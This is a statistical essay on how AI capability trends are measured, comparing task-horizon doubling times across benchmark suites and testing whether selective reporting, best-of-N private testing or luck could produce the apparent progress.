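Three groups have measured horizons for offensive cybersecurity, which means finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five benchmarks, with tasks lasting from half a second to 25 hours. The horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's rate, but the best models reached only six minutes. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus's doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The best models Lyptus tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had horizons of about three hours, while METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on METR's own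 tasks.

The third group is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI uses 80% horizons and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

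AISI also calculated METR's doubling time for 80% horizons over the same period and got 4.2 months. This is the fairest comparison of rates between two organisations, because it matches both the period and the success level. The newest models then did better than the trend on AISI's suite, as Claude Mythos Preview also did on METR's. This agreement is more informative than two similar slopes, because an artifact of one suite would not be expected to produce a jump on the other at the same model. By then, however, both suites had few tasks left that were hard enough to test the newest models. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

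The measured growth rate is faster in mathematics. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* uses 50 problems that the Project Euler website published between May 2025 and April 2026, so most were new when the models attempted them. The longest time horizon rose from about five minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4 a year later, and a line fitted to the seven record-setting models gives a doubling time of about 75 days. The human time for each problem is the average time of the five fastest solvers, who may be much faster than METR's professionals.

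The same study suggests caution in comparing levels between suites, because the software around a model may affect its horizon. GPT-5's horizon rose from 34 minutes to 86 when researchers ran it inside software that broke problems into steps and retried them. With similar software, Grok 4 Fast's rose from 19 minutes to 104. These weren't controlled comparisons, but the second gain equals 2.4 doublings, or about six months of progress on this suite, without a new model.

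### Text-based work from across the economy

The suite that differs most from METR's comes from a group at MIT. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in their jobs. The tasks come from fields ranging from management to food service, and few resemble coding exercises. After 41 language models wrote responses, people with experience of the work, rather than a program, judged whether a manager would accept each response without edits. They gave over 60,000 ratings.

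The length of tasks that a model could handle at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which appears to strongly support METR's faster estimates. But the best models' success rate on tasks that take people about 1.5 hours rose slowly, from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

Both figures are correct, and they differ so much because longer tasks are barely harder for AI in this suite. A task ten times longer lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27, so b is about 0.08 per doubling of length. Going from 60% to 70% raises the log-odds by 0.44 over 15 months, or 0.35 a year. Dividing 0.08 by 0.35 gives 0.23 years, or about 2.8 months. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, the log-odds fell by 1.08 for a tenfold increase in length, four times as steeply.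 With that slope, the same yearly gain would double the horizon every 11 months.

A b of 0.08 is also far below METR's cutoff of 0.25, so by METR's rule these tasks shouldn't have a time horizon. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates for this reason. They couldn't distinguish the slope from zero in about half of the job families, including legal work and healthcare support. Errors in the reported task times can flatten a slope, but they consider it implausible that such errors explain the whole difference from METR's data, because the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5.

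Odds of success give a better comparison than doubling times here. With METR's average b of 0.6 and its doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023, the odds of success on a task of fixed length multiply by about five each year. On the labour-market tasks, they multiply by about 1.4. Some of this gap may come from the ratings, since a worker who rejects a few perfectly good answers caps the success rate. The responses were also limited to 700 words, and the tasks didn't involve opening files or using software. Still, success is rising on both suites but at different rates, a difference that doesn't show up in the matching doubling times.

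To catch such cases, Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of estimated AI difficulty against human time with every set of horizons, so that readers can see any flat stretches.

### Agreement on direction, form and rate

| Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's revised software suite | Since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| SWE-bench Verified, from METR's original study | Late 2023 to 2024 | 2.3 months, probably too short |
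| Mock AIME, from METR | To early 2025 | About 3 months |
| Tesla self-driving, from METR | To 2025 | About 20 months |
| Five cybersecurity benchmarks, from Peters | About 2020 to 2025 | About 5 months |
| Lyptus cybersecurity tasks, from The Decoder | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI cybersecurity tasks, 80% horizon | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months |
| *Project Euler* | March 2025 to March 2026 | 2.5 months |
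| Labour-market tasks, from Mertens and colleagues | Mid-2024 to late 2025 | 2.7 months, on a nearly flat curve |

Every suite in the table shows newer models doing better. That is strong evidence that measured progress isn't peculiar to METR's tasks.

The agreement on an exponential form is weaker than it looks, because suites built independently but analysed in the same way can share a mistake in the analysis. Most of these studies borrowed METR's method, including its logarithmic scale, and fitted a straight line to a handful of record-setting models. Over a year or two, many rising curves look straight on such a scale. Ge and colleagues showed this by fitting a sigmoid to METR's own data.

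A change of rate that appears in several suites at the same time is harder to explain away. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which isn't limited to coding, also sped up in early 2024. Lyptus's doubling time has also been shorter since 2024. If METR's selection of tasks had caused the change, the other two should not have sped up. But reasoning models, trained heavily on problems with checkable answers, arrived later in 2024 and could have raised scores on all three. The date of the change is also uncertain, because the method behind Epoch's estimate often finds an acceleration in simulated data that contains none.

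The suites agree only loosely on the rate. A horizon that doubles every 5.7 months grows about fourfold in a year, while one that doubles every 2.5 months grows 28-fold. Anyone planning around a particular date would need to know which rate applies to the work in question. The cybersecurity and software rates are close, but METR's suite already contains cybersecurity tasks, so the two fields aren't entirely separate.

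### Two checks with Epoch's benchmarks

Epoch's capability scores are a useful comparison because the 38 benchmarks behind them include none of METR's own tasks. Ho and colleagues took the models that had both a capability score and a METR horizon, and used about 60% of them to fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the horizon. They then used the line to predict the horizons of the rest. The R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.85. Single benchmarks mostly did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough models in common with METR. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than giving every model the average horizon.

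An R² of 0.85 shows that two measures made from different tasks rank models similarly. It is weaker evidence about the rate of progress, because any two quantities that rise over the same years will correlate. If release date accounts for 90% of the variation in each measure and the rest is unrelated noise, the correlation between them is 0.9 and the R² is 0.81. A stricter test would subtract the time trend from both measures and check whether models ahead of the trend on one are also ahead on the other.

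The second check is for benchmark gaming. Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as "optimized for" if any of eight large developers had ever published a score on it. Benchmarks that were not optimized for included a test of guessing where a photograph was taken, a factory-building video game and a creative writing test. To keep the difficulty similar, they used only benchmarks created since 2024. That left nine that were optimized for, and they chose ten that were not. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group, including one shared benchmark in both to align the scales, and repeated this with different shared benchmarks.

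Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the benchmarks that developers report. Ho and colleagues describe this as a sixth of a year's progress, which fits the rate of 0.69 units a year since April 2024. At the long-run rate of 0.55 units a year, it is closer to a fifth of a year.

They then tested whether randomly chosen groups of benchmarks would differ by this much. For each shared benchmark, they randomly split the other benchmarks into two groups 100 times and measured the gap between the groups. Depending on the shared benchmark, 10% to 37% of these splits gave a gap as large as the real one, so the difference could easily be chance.

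This suggests that any inflation isn't large, though a test with 19 benchmarks could miss a modest effect. The test also compares levels averaged over all the models, not slopes. If the gap grew steadily from zero over two years, an average of 0.12 would mean a gap of 0.24 by the end, or growth of 0.12 a year, which is about a sixth of the recent rate of progress. The labels are also imperfect, because developers can train on material that resembles a benchmark without reporting a score on it, or report a score on a benchmark they did no special training for.

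Ho and colleagues also recalculated the trend 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the rates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. So the trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks, but the choice of benchmarks alone can change the rate by about a fifth in either direction.

### Costa's audit of the evidence

A long list of suites can make it seem that there is more independent evidence than there is. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the public data couldn't support the analysis, and so audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions as of 12 August 2026. It contains 71 quantitative findings, nearly all of them benchmark results. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme supplied 52 of these (73.2%), and only six came from peer-reviewed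 publications.

Costa summarised this concentration with the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is 0.5 for two sources with half the findings each (0.25 + 0.25) and 1 for one source with all of them. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equally sized sources that would be just as concentrated. Here METR's share contributes 0.732², or 0.536, and the 15 other sources together add about 0.006, so H is 0.542. Since 1/0.542 is 1.85, the record's 16 named sources are, by this measure, about as diverse as two equally sized ones.

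The effective number of sources depends on what counts as a finding. The audit includes 26 systems with METR horizons at both 50% and 80% success, which would account for all 52 of METR's findings. Both horizons for a system come from the same test runs. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 26 out of 45, or 58%, and raise the effective number of sources to about 2.9. Costa also selected systems partly because they had the data needed to relate training computation to capability. He cautions that the percentages describe this audit, not the whole literature. The table above lists more sources than the audit counted.

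METR's dominance still matters because its 52 findings share one set of tasks and one way of fitting curves. A flaw in either would affect them all, so they are not separate confirmations.

### Putting two suites on one scale

Comparing rates across suites is easier when the same models have taken both. Costa did this for seven models that METR had measured on its first suite and on the revised one, using this equation:

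log₂(new horizon) = α + β·log₂(old horizon)

If β is 1, moving to the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor, and the doubling time stays the same. The estimate of β was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so each doubling on the old tasks corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones. METR's doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks. Dividing that by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 days METR found on the new ones.

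Costa calculated that with seven models, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if β differed from 1 by at least about 0.25. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.1, it would need about 31 models, assuming the same noise and spread of ability. AISI calculated doubling times of 4.7 months for its own tasks and 4.2 months for METR's, which differ by about a tenth. Researchers would currently have trouble telling whether that difference is real.

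The choice of scale also matters. Costa compared six models on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a revision with harder questions and more answer options. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.976 on the logit scale, 1.312 in raw percentages and 1.984 with logarithms of the scores. The logit slope is close to 1, as if the revision had made the test harder by a fixed amount for every model. An analyst could therefore use the same twelve scores to report that models improve at about the same rate on both tests or almost twice as fast on one of them.

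### Causes that every suite shares

Different suites mostly test the same models. A handful of companies build nearly all the models that set records, and they tend to release a flagship model once it beats its predecessor on the tests they follow. If this release schedule helps make progress look smooth, it will do so on every suite.

Developers' priorities are another cause shared across suites, because reinforcement learning on easily scored tasks can raise results on most benchmarks, whoever built them. METR adds that people may build new benchmarks in fields where they expect progress within months, which would bias the whole collection towards fast-moving fields. It also notes that its nine benchmarks hardly test the skills required for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

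Suites also share benchmarks and data. GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld, Video-MME and the mock AIME appear in both METR's comparison and Epoch's index, and METR took some of the scores directly from Epoch. The index also includes Cybench, whose completion times Peters used as the main guide for estimating how long other security tasks take. Peters later agreed that Cybench's times aren't very comparable with other human times and might explain much of the low six-minute horizon.

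The human times in METR's nine-benchmark comparison partly depend on one person's estimates. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, worked through 28 questions to get times for the MATH benchmark, based the LiveCodeBench times on memories of practising for job interviews, and estimated how contestants divide their time on the AIME. If Kwa is unusually fast only on easy problems, the slopes for all three benchmarks are too steep.

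The formula for correlated forecasts, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), shows how much such sharing reduces the evidence from n suites. If the errors in the rates from eight suites have an average correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the eight are worth about 1.8 independent suites. Adding more suites of the same kind barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is two. Nobody has a good estimate of ρ. The correlation between models' scores on different suites isn't a substitute, because general ability would make those scores correlate even if the suites' errors were independent.

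A new suite is therefore most useful if it differs from existing ones in the feature under suspicion. For example, the labour-market tasks use human raters instead of automatic grading. Success rates improve more slowly on these tasks, which is some evidence that METR's rate doesn't carry over to ordinary work. But the tasks also differ from METR's in many other ways, so the grading may not be the reason for the slower improvement.

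It would also help to test the same group of older models on each new suite. Costa recommends a fixed panel of open-weight models, which anyone can download, so that researchers can still run them after companies withdraw closed models. With about 30 such models covering a wide range of ability, researchers could estimate how a doubling on one suite translates to another suite. At the time of the audit, none of its 35 open-weight models had a METR time horizon.

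## Simulating which results get reported

Testing on more suites can't remove a cause that affects all of them, such as companies' choices about which versions and scores to make public. A simulation in which models never improve estimates how much of a trend those choices could produce on their own.

### The procedure

1. Draw each model's true ability from a distribution that never changes, so that models from 2026 are no better on average than those from 2023.
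2. Add measurement error, since a score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test.
3. Apply the suspected selection rule and discard the other results.
4. Fit a line to what is left, using the same method as for the real chart, and note its slope.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times, and count how many simulated slopes are at least as steep as the real one.

If only three in a thousand simulated slopes are as steep as the real one, this selection rule is unlikely to explain the real trend, but if three hundred are, the real slope is little evidence of progress.

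The simulated slope depends heavily on the spread of ability among models and the size of the measurement error. Researchers could produce almost any slope by choosing these numbers freely, so they should estimate both from data, for example by comparing models released at about the same time and by testing the same model repeatedly.

Selection rules also affect a chart in different ways. Plotting only the record score makes the line rise, quickly at first and then more slowly unless the number of models grows. Reporting the best of N versions makes every score too high, but it creates a trend only if N grows. If companies publish only improvements, the record rises just as it would if they published everything, but the chart lacks the failures that would show that selection produced the rise.

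A company that drops unfavourable benchmarks can announce false progress more easily than it can produce a rising trend. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one, and chance typically shifts each score by 1.8 points, as on a 500-question test where both models average 80%. The new model will score higher on about half of the benchmarks, by two points on average. A company that reports only those can announce a two-point gain with every generation. But the reported scores are about one point too high in every generation, so a chart of them would stay flat.

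### How a record rises when nothing improves

One case needs no computer. Suppose scores have an exponential tail, which means that each extra point is equally hard to come by, however high the score already is. Set the average score to 1. The expected best of N scores is then

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

Light bulbs with exponential lifetimes show why. If N bulbs each last an hour on average, the first one fails after an average of 1/N hours. The other N − 1 bulbs still have an average of one hour left each, so the next failure takes another 1/(N − 1) hours on average, and so on until the last bulb, which lasts one more hour on average. The sum of these waits is the expected lifetime of the longest-lasting bulb.

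For large N, the sum is close to ln N + 0.58, so each doubling of N adds about ln 2, or 0.69. The normal distribution has a thinner tail, so its record rises by less with each doubling. The table gives the expected best score in both cases, with normal scores measured in standard deviations above the mean.

| Models so far | Best, exponential tail | Rise | Best, normal distribution | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
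| 10 | 2.93 | | 1.54 | |
| 20 | 3.60 | 0.67 | 1.87 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 4.28 | 0.68 | 2.16 | 0.29 |
| 80 | 4.97 | 0.69 | 2.43 | 0.27 |

If the number of models doubles every year, the exponential case gives an almost perfectly straight line even with no progress. If the score is the logarithm of a time horizon, a straight line means that the horizon grows exponentially, as on METR's chart.

Sports statisticians have considered the same explanation for why world records keep being broken. *On the records* (2017) describes a model by Yang in which the number of competitors grows exponentially while their abilities stay the same. Records are then broken at a steady rate. If the number of competitors doubles each year, this year's entrants always make up about half of everyone who has ever competed, so the all-time best has about an even chance of being among them. But Yang concluded that population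 growth wasn't the main reason Olympic records were broken so rapidly.

Picking the best of a growing number of models is also unlikely to be the main reason for METR's trend. Since 2023, METR's horizon has doubled every 131 days, which is 2.8 doublings a year. If the number of models doubled yearly, the best result would rise each year by 0.69 times the average height of the tail. To produce this trend alone, that average would have to be about four doublings, and the middle half of the models released in any year would span a factor of about 20 in time horizon. That might be true of all models, including small and cheap ones, but it is hard to believe for the flagship models on the chart.

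The order of releases also counts against this explanation. The tables in earlier sections include five Claude models measured on METR's revised tasks, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview, and each has a longer horizon than the one before. If the horizons were random draws, they would come out in rising order once in 120 times. Anthropic could produce that order by discarding every version that failed to beat its predecessor, but if nothing were improving, the typical number of versions it had to try would grow about 2.7-fold with each release. The gaps between the five releases were roughly three, six, two and two months, so they didn't lengthen as the number of versions would have.

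Luck in measurement is an even weaker explanation. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to a standard error of about half a doubling. With errors of that size, the luckiest of 80 equally able models would score about 1.2 doublings above its true horizon, but the record rose by about eight doublings from the first GPT-4 to Mythos Preview.

### Medians and retests

These calculations suggest two checks that anyone with enough data can make without a simulation.

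The median score should stay flat if models aren't improving. In the exponential example, the median is always 0.69, while the record climbs from 2.93 to 4.97. This check needs results for ordinary and failed models as well as record-setting ones. If companies release only versions that beat the record, the median of the released models will rise with the record.

Record-holders should also do worse when someone tests them again, to the extent that luck put them on top. If true abilities and measurement errors both follow normal distributions, the share of a winner's lead that survives a retest is on average

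(variance of true ability) / (variance of true ability + variance of measurement error)

If the two variances are equal, half the lead disappears on a retest. If the models are all equally good, all of it does. If measurement is nearly perfect, almost all of the lead survives, even when the winner came from an unchanging distribution, because the developer was lucky in training and the model really is better. So a winner that keeps its lead on a retest didn't win only because of measurement error, but its success doesn't show that typical models are improving.

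Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, ran such retests on 14 benchmarks by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half at random, ranking the models on one half, and scoring the winner on the other. Across 200 splits per benchmark, winners scored an average of 2.38 percentage points lower on the second half. Winners' scores on the full benchmarks should be inflated by less, roughly 1.7 points, because luck affects scores less when there are more tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

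They also developed a correction that needs no fresh tasks. It repeatedly draws smaller random samples from a benchmark's own tasks, with repeats allowed, and measures how far the winner's score on each sample exceeds its score on the whole benchmark. In the split-half test, the correction reduced the average error for winners from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew every model's true ability, winners scored 1.41 points too high before the correction and 0.21 after it.

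On the real SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, with 173 entries and 500 tasks, two systems tied for first at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score is 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Many announcements of a new best system may therefore have reflected only luck.

The best published score rose by nine points by the end of 2025, even counting from the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3 before the year began. The inflation affects both old and new records, so much of it cancels when you subtract one from the other. A chart like this can therefore show the year's trend correctly even if half of the steps within it are wrong.

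METR's change of tasks in January 2026 partly retested its record-holding models. If luck had put the recent ones on top, they should have fallen back, and they didn't. But most of the tasks were the same or similar, so much of any luck would have carried over. Neither METR's revision nor the split-half test can rule out training towards the test.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of reporting only the best of N results comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between anonymous models. A Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into scores, and the difference between two models' scores determines the odds that one beats the other. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

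*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) looked for models that companies were testing privately on Chatbot Arena. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected about 5,900 match-ups and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They found 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Companies didn't have to publish the scores of versions they decided not to release.

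They then simulated the benefit of choosing the best of several versions of a model. With an average score of 1,200, trying 20 versions raised the expected best score by about 50 points, although the summary at the start of the same section gives about 100 points for ten versions. In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because the weaker family's developer could test several versions, while the stronger family's developer could submit only one.

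The size of the effect depends on how much the versions really differ. Singh and colleagues give this approximate formula for the rise in the best score:

√(σ_true² + σ_noise²) × √(2 ln N)

Here σ_true is the spread in the versions' true scores, and σ_noise is the error from a limited number of votes, which is about 347 divided by the square root of that number. With 3,000 votes per version, σ_noise is 6.3 points. For 50 identical versions, the formula then gives a rise of 17.7 points, entirely due to luck, and if their true scores instead have a spread of 20 points, it gives nearly 60.

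The second factor in this formula is too large for moderate N. For 50 versions it is 2.80, while the exact expected maximum of 50 normal draws is 2.25 standard deviations. Using the exact value reduces the rise to 14 points for identical versions and 47 for different ones. A 14-point lead means winning 52% of votes against an otherwise equal model, and a 47-point lead means 57%.

The leaderboard's operators, Arena, replied that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary and that the true benefit was much smaller, around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. They added that it would shrink towards zero as visitors kept voting. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation confuses getting a lucky score with choosing a truly better version. The operators consider helping companies find their best version part of a benchmark's job.

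Both sides are largely right about their own case. The operators simulated identical versions and found a gain of 11 points, close to the 14 expected from luck. Singh and colleagues consider different versions more realistic, and choosing among those does bring a larger and more lasting gain, because luck has less influence on which version comes top. By the retest formula, about 43 of the 47 points would remain after any number of fresh votes.

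Singh and colleagues' field evidence doesn't establish how large the spread is. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, and the 17-point difference is only about 1.1 times its standard error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. That 38-point difference is about 2.2 standard errors, which suggests it is real, but one pair isn't enough to estimate the spread.

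For a trend, growth in the number of versions tested matters more than the number itself. If every company had always tested 50 versions, all the scores would be too high by a similar amount and the slope would be right. If companies went from ten versions to 50 over several years, the best score would rise by about 15 points, assuming a true spread of 20. That effect is modest, and most of it would come from versions that Arena's visitors really do prefer. Fresh tasks and independent suites can test whether those versions are better at anything else.

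The operators promised a safeguard that amounts to a retest. If a company has tested more than ten models in parallel, its scores will be provisional until 2,000 new votes come in after release. Benchmarks with a fixed set of questions don't receive new data like this.

A simulation of private testing also has to account for the similarity between versions of one model. They tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so testing 27 of them gives a company fewer than 27 independent chances of a lucky score. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain from luck is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors.

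In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured this correlation for five versions of a small Qwen model, using a combined score from two benchmarks. It was 0.46 when they imagined a test with different questions and 0.92 when they imagined one whose knowledge section covered different subjects. At a correlation of 0.46, 27 versions leave as much room for luck as nine independent ones, and at 0.92 they leave only as much as two. Simulating 27 independent draws will therefore overstate the possible effect of luck.

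Small leads between models are often a bigger problem for a leaderboard than hidden testing. Yang and Chen also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even if nobody had tested any versions in private.

### Counting records

If scores are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, the expected number of records depends only on the number of attempts. The latest of n attempts is as likely as any other to be the best so far, so its chance of setting a record is 1/n. The expected number of records is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, the same sum as before, which is 5.2 for 100 attempts and 7.5 for 1,000. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, so assuming a fatter tail doesn't let luck explain more records.

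*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) compares this prediction with 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine domains. The AI data cover 385 tasks and 10,439 algorithms from Papers with Code, a website that collected published benchmark results. The other domains include superconducting materials, protein structures, Formula 1 racing and data-science contests.

All nine domains had the same three patterns:

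- Records came in bursts with long gaps in between.
- The number of records grew faster than the logarithm of the number of attempts, which is what luck predicts, but more slowly than the number of attempts itself.
- Waiting times were related. The longer it had been since the last record, the longer the wait for the next one tended to be.

With independent draws, the time since the last record doesn't help predict the next wait, so the last pattern is also evidence against pure luck. Growth in the number of competitors can't explain the results either, because Yin and Wang count by attempts rather than years. The median result also rises modestly in the example tasks they plot.

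They explain this with a mixture of radical and incremental attempts. In their model, a solution has many parts, each with its own score. A radical attempt replaces all the parts at random, like designing a new racing car from scratch. An incremental attempt keeps the best car so far and replaces one part, such as the gearbox. Once someone finds a better gearbox, the search moves to the next part.

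Each improvement to the same part makes the next one harder, as with any record. Moving to a new part makes improvement easier again, so one success often leads to several more. In this model, the number of records grows roughly as n/ln n, where n is the number of attempts. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 multiplies the number of records by almost seven, while luck alone would add only 2.3. The share of radical attempts hardly affects this long-run growth, as long as some attempts are incremental.

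The model also predicts that competitors should set records faster when they can see the best solution and build on it. Yin and Wang tested this with programming contests that kept solutions secret for the first two days. Contestants set about 2.3 times as many records in open phases as in secret ones of the same length.

However, publication habits could distort the test for AI. Researchers have little reason to publish a method that does worse than existing ones, so published results probably overrepresent record-setting methods.

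Suppose researchers make 400 attempts at a task, and the results differ only by luck. On average, they would set 6.6 records. If they publish every record but only one in 20 of the other results, about 26 results appear. An analyst who assumed these were all the attempts would expect 3.9 records but find 6.6. The AI tasks in Yin and Wang's data average 27 results each, so this kind of bias could matter a great deal.

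Selective reporting could also make waiting times look related. If researchers publish most failures on some tasks and hardly any on others, the first group will have long gaps between published records and the second group short ones. When the tasks are pooled, long gaps would then tend to occur with other long gaps, even if every attempt were independent.

Two things limit this objection. First, the bias stops growing in long series. With one failure in 20 published, the excess levels off at about three records, while the gap between Yin and Wang's data and the logarithm keeps widening. Second, the same patterns appear in contests on Kaggle, a data-science website. These contests average about 2,800 submissions each, many of them failures. Contestants may still test ideas privately and submit only the promising ones, but scientific publishing can't be causing the patterns there.

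So luck alone is a poor explanation of how records fall in these nine domains. The AI data are among the weaker evidence because the series are short and probably incomplete. Rejecting luck also doesn't rule out training towards the test, since a team that tunes its system to one benchmark part by part would also set records in bursts, and more often than random draws would.

The sizes of the improvements are less informative than their number. *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) found that successive records on machine-learning benchmarks tend to bring smaller gains, though the decline is much weaker than in speedrunning, where people race to finish video games. Gains could shrink either because the records are lucky draws from a normal distribution or because real progress is getting harder.

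Bursts and long gaps on individual tasks also don't match the smooth lines on METR's and Epoch's charts well, unless they average out over many tasks.

### Comparing a simulation with a simpler one

A null simulation can be as simple as a few random draws. Researchers can also simulate companies, customers and regulators that respond to one another, but then it is harder to tell which part produced the result.

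*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of this kind with six AI companies, 51 groups of customers, a regulator, investors and news media. Language models made the decisions of the companies, the regulator and the investors in some runs, and fixed rules made them in others. Each company's published score was the highest of all its noisy measurements so far, so it could never fall. Under that rule, the published score of a model that never changed would still rise by about 2.2 times its typical measurement error over 40 rounds of testing.

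They used the market to study whether private benchmarks are more accurate than public ones. For each of 13 benchmarks, they measured the gap between the published score and how well the models served customers with matching needs. When the benchmarks went from public to private, the gap shrank on ten and widened on three.

In the simulation, making a benchmark private also changes how much each ability counts towards the score. Suppose a clinical benchmark weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35, and a model scores 0.4 on knowledge and 0.7 on reasoning. If the private version weights the two equally, the model's overall score rises from 0.505 to 0.55, although the model is no more useful to doctors. The ability scores and equal weights in this example are invented, but the gap did widen on three of the simulated benchmarks, including the clinical one, where the change in weights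 was the cause.

Dave and colleagues compared their result with simpler alternatives, including one in which benchmarks went private but kept their public weights. In that version, the gap on each of the three benchmarks widened in 40–70% of runs, about as often as expected by chance. When the weights also changed, all three gaps widened in all ten runs where language models made the decisions. This suggests that the change in weights, rather than secrecy or noise, caused the widening.

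Another alternative left out the market's response. It used the companies' abilities at the end of a run to calculate their scores with both sets of weights. This gave the right direction of change for all 13 benchmarks. In the runs with fixed rules, the new weights accounted for 93–96% of the change in the gap, so the companies' reaction to private testing contributed very little.

The market mattered in one respect, because companies had to spend some time investing in the skills that benchmarks reward before the final pattern appeared. When the researchers used the companies' abilities from the start of a run, the same sum gave the wrong direction on three benchmarks. A regression on starting conditions explained 97% of the variation in the results, but most of that fit came from differences in weights that the researchers had fixed in advance, so it doesn't show how much the market added.

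If researchers simulate competing AI laboratories and get a smooth exponential, they should likewise check whether random draws from a growing number of models, or steady progress with ordinary measurement error, would give the same line. If all three fit, researchers can't use the line to tell them apart and will have to compare something else, such as the median model or the results of retests.

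## Simulating abrupt gains beneath an average score

An average over many abrupt gains can be smooth, so bursts of records on individual benchmarks are compatible with steady lines on METR's and Epoch's charts. A simple simulation is enough to show this.

### How sudden switches add up to a smooth curve

Suppose a suite has K tasks. AI always fails each task until a certain date and always solves it afterwards. The dates are independent random draws from one distribution, and F(t) is the probability that a task's date comes before time t. The average score is then the share of tasks whose date has passed:

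score(t) = (number of tasks with dates before t) / K

On average this equals F(t). Call that value p. Each task adds 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over K independent tasks divides the variance by K, so the typical random error in the score is

√(p(1 − p)/K)

The error is largest when AI has solved half the tasks, at about 0.16 for 10 tasks and 0.03 for the 228 in METR's January suite.

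| Tasks in the suite | Random error at p = 0.5 | Effect of one task on the score | Chance of no gain when the expected gain is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 points | 10 points | 60% |
| 50 | 7 points | 2 points | 8% |
| 228 | 3 points | 0.4 points | Less than 1 in 100,000 |

Short stretches of the curve are noisier than the whole. With 228 tasks, a period with an expected gain of 5 points will typically produce a gain of between 3.6 and 6.4 points. A chart covering several years can therefore look steady even though chance raises or lowers the gain between successive models by nearly a third.

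Each skill in this simulation improves abruptly, but the rising average reflects a real gain in capability because solved tasks stay solved. Still, a smooth average doesn't show that each skill is improving steadily, or that anyone can predict when AI will manage a particular task.

### Tasks that fall together

The average score rises smoothly only if the tasks become solvable at different times. If one advance makes a fifth of them solvable at once, the score jumps by 20 points, however many tasks there are.

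Weaker correlations between tasks also increase the random error. By the formula for correlated forecasts, 228 tasks whose outcomes have an average correlation of only 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent ones, which brings the error back up to 16 points. A smooth line on a large suite is therefore some evidence that no single advance solved a large share of the tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families among METR's 228 tasks, with up to 20 similar tasks in a family. If the families were equal in size and all the tasks in a family became solvable at once, the random error would be 5.6 points instead of 3.3. METR limits the influence of large families by weighting each task by one over the square root of its family's size.

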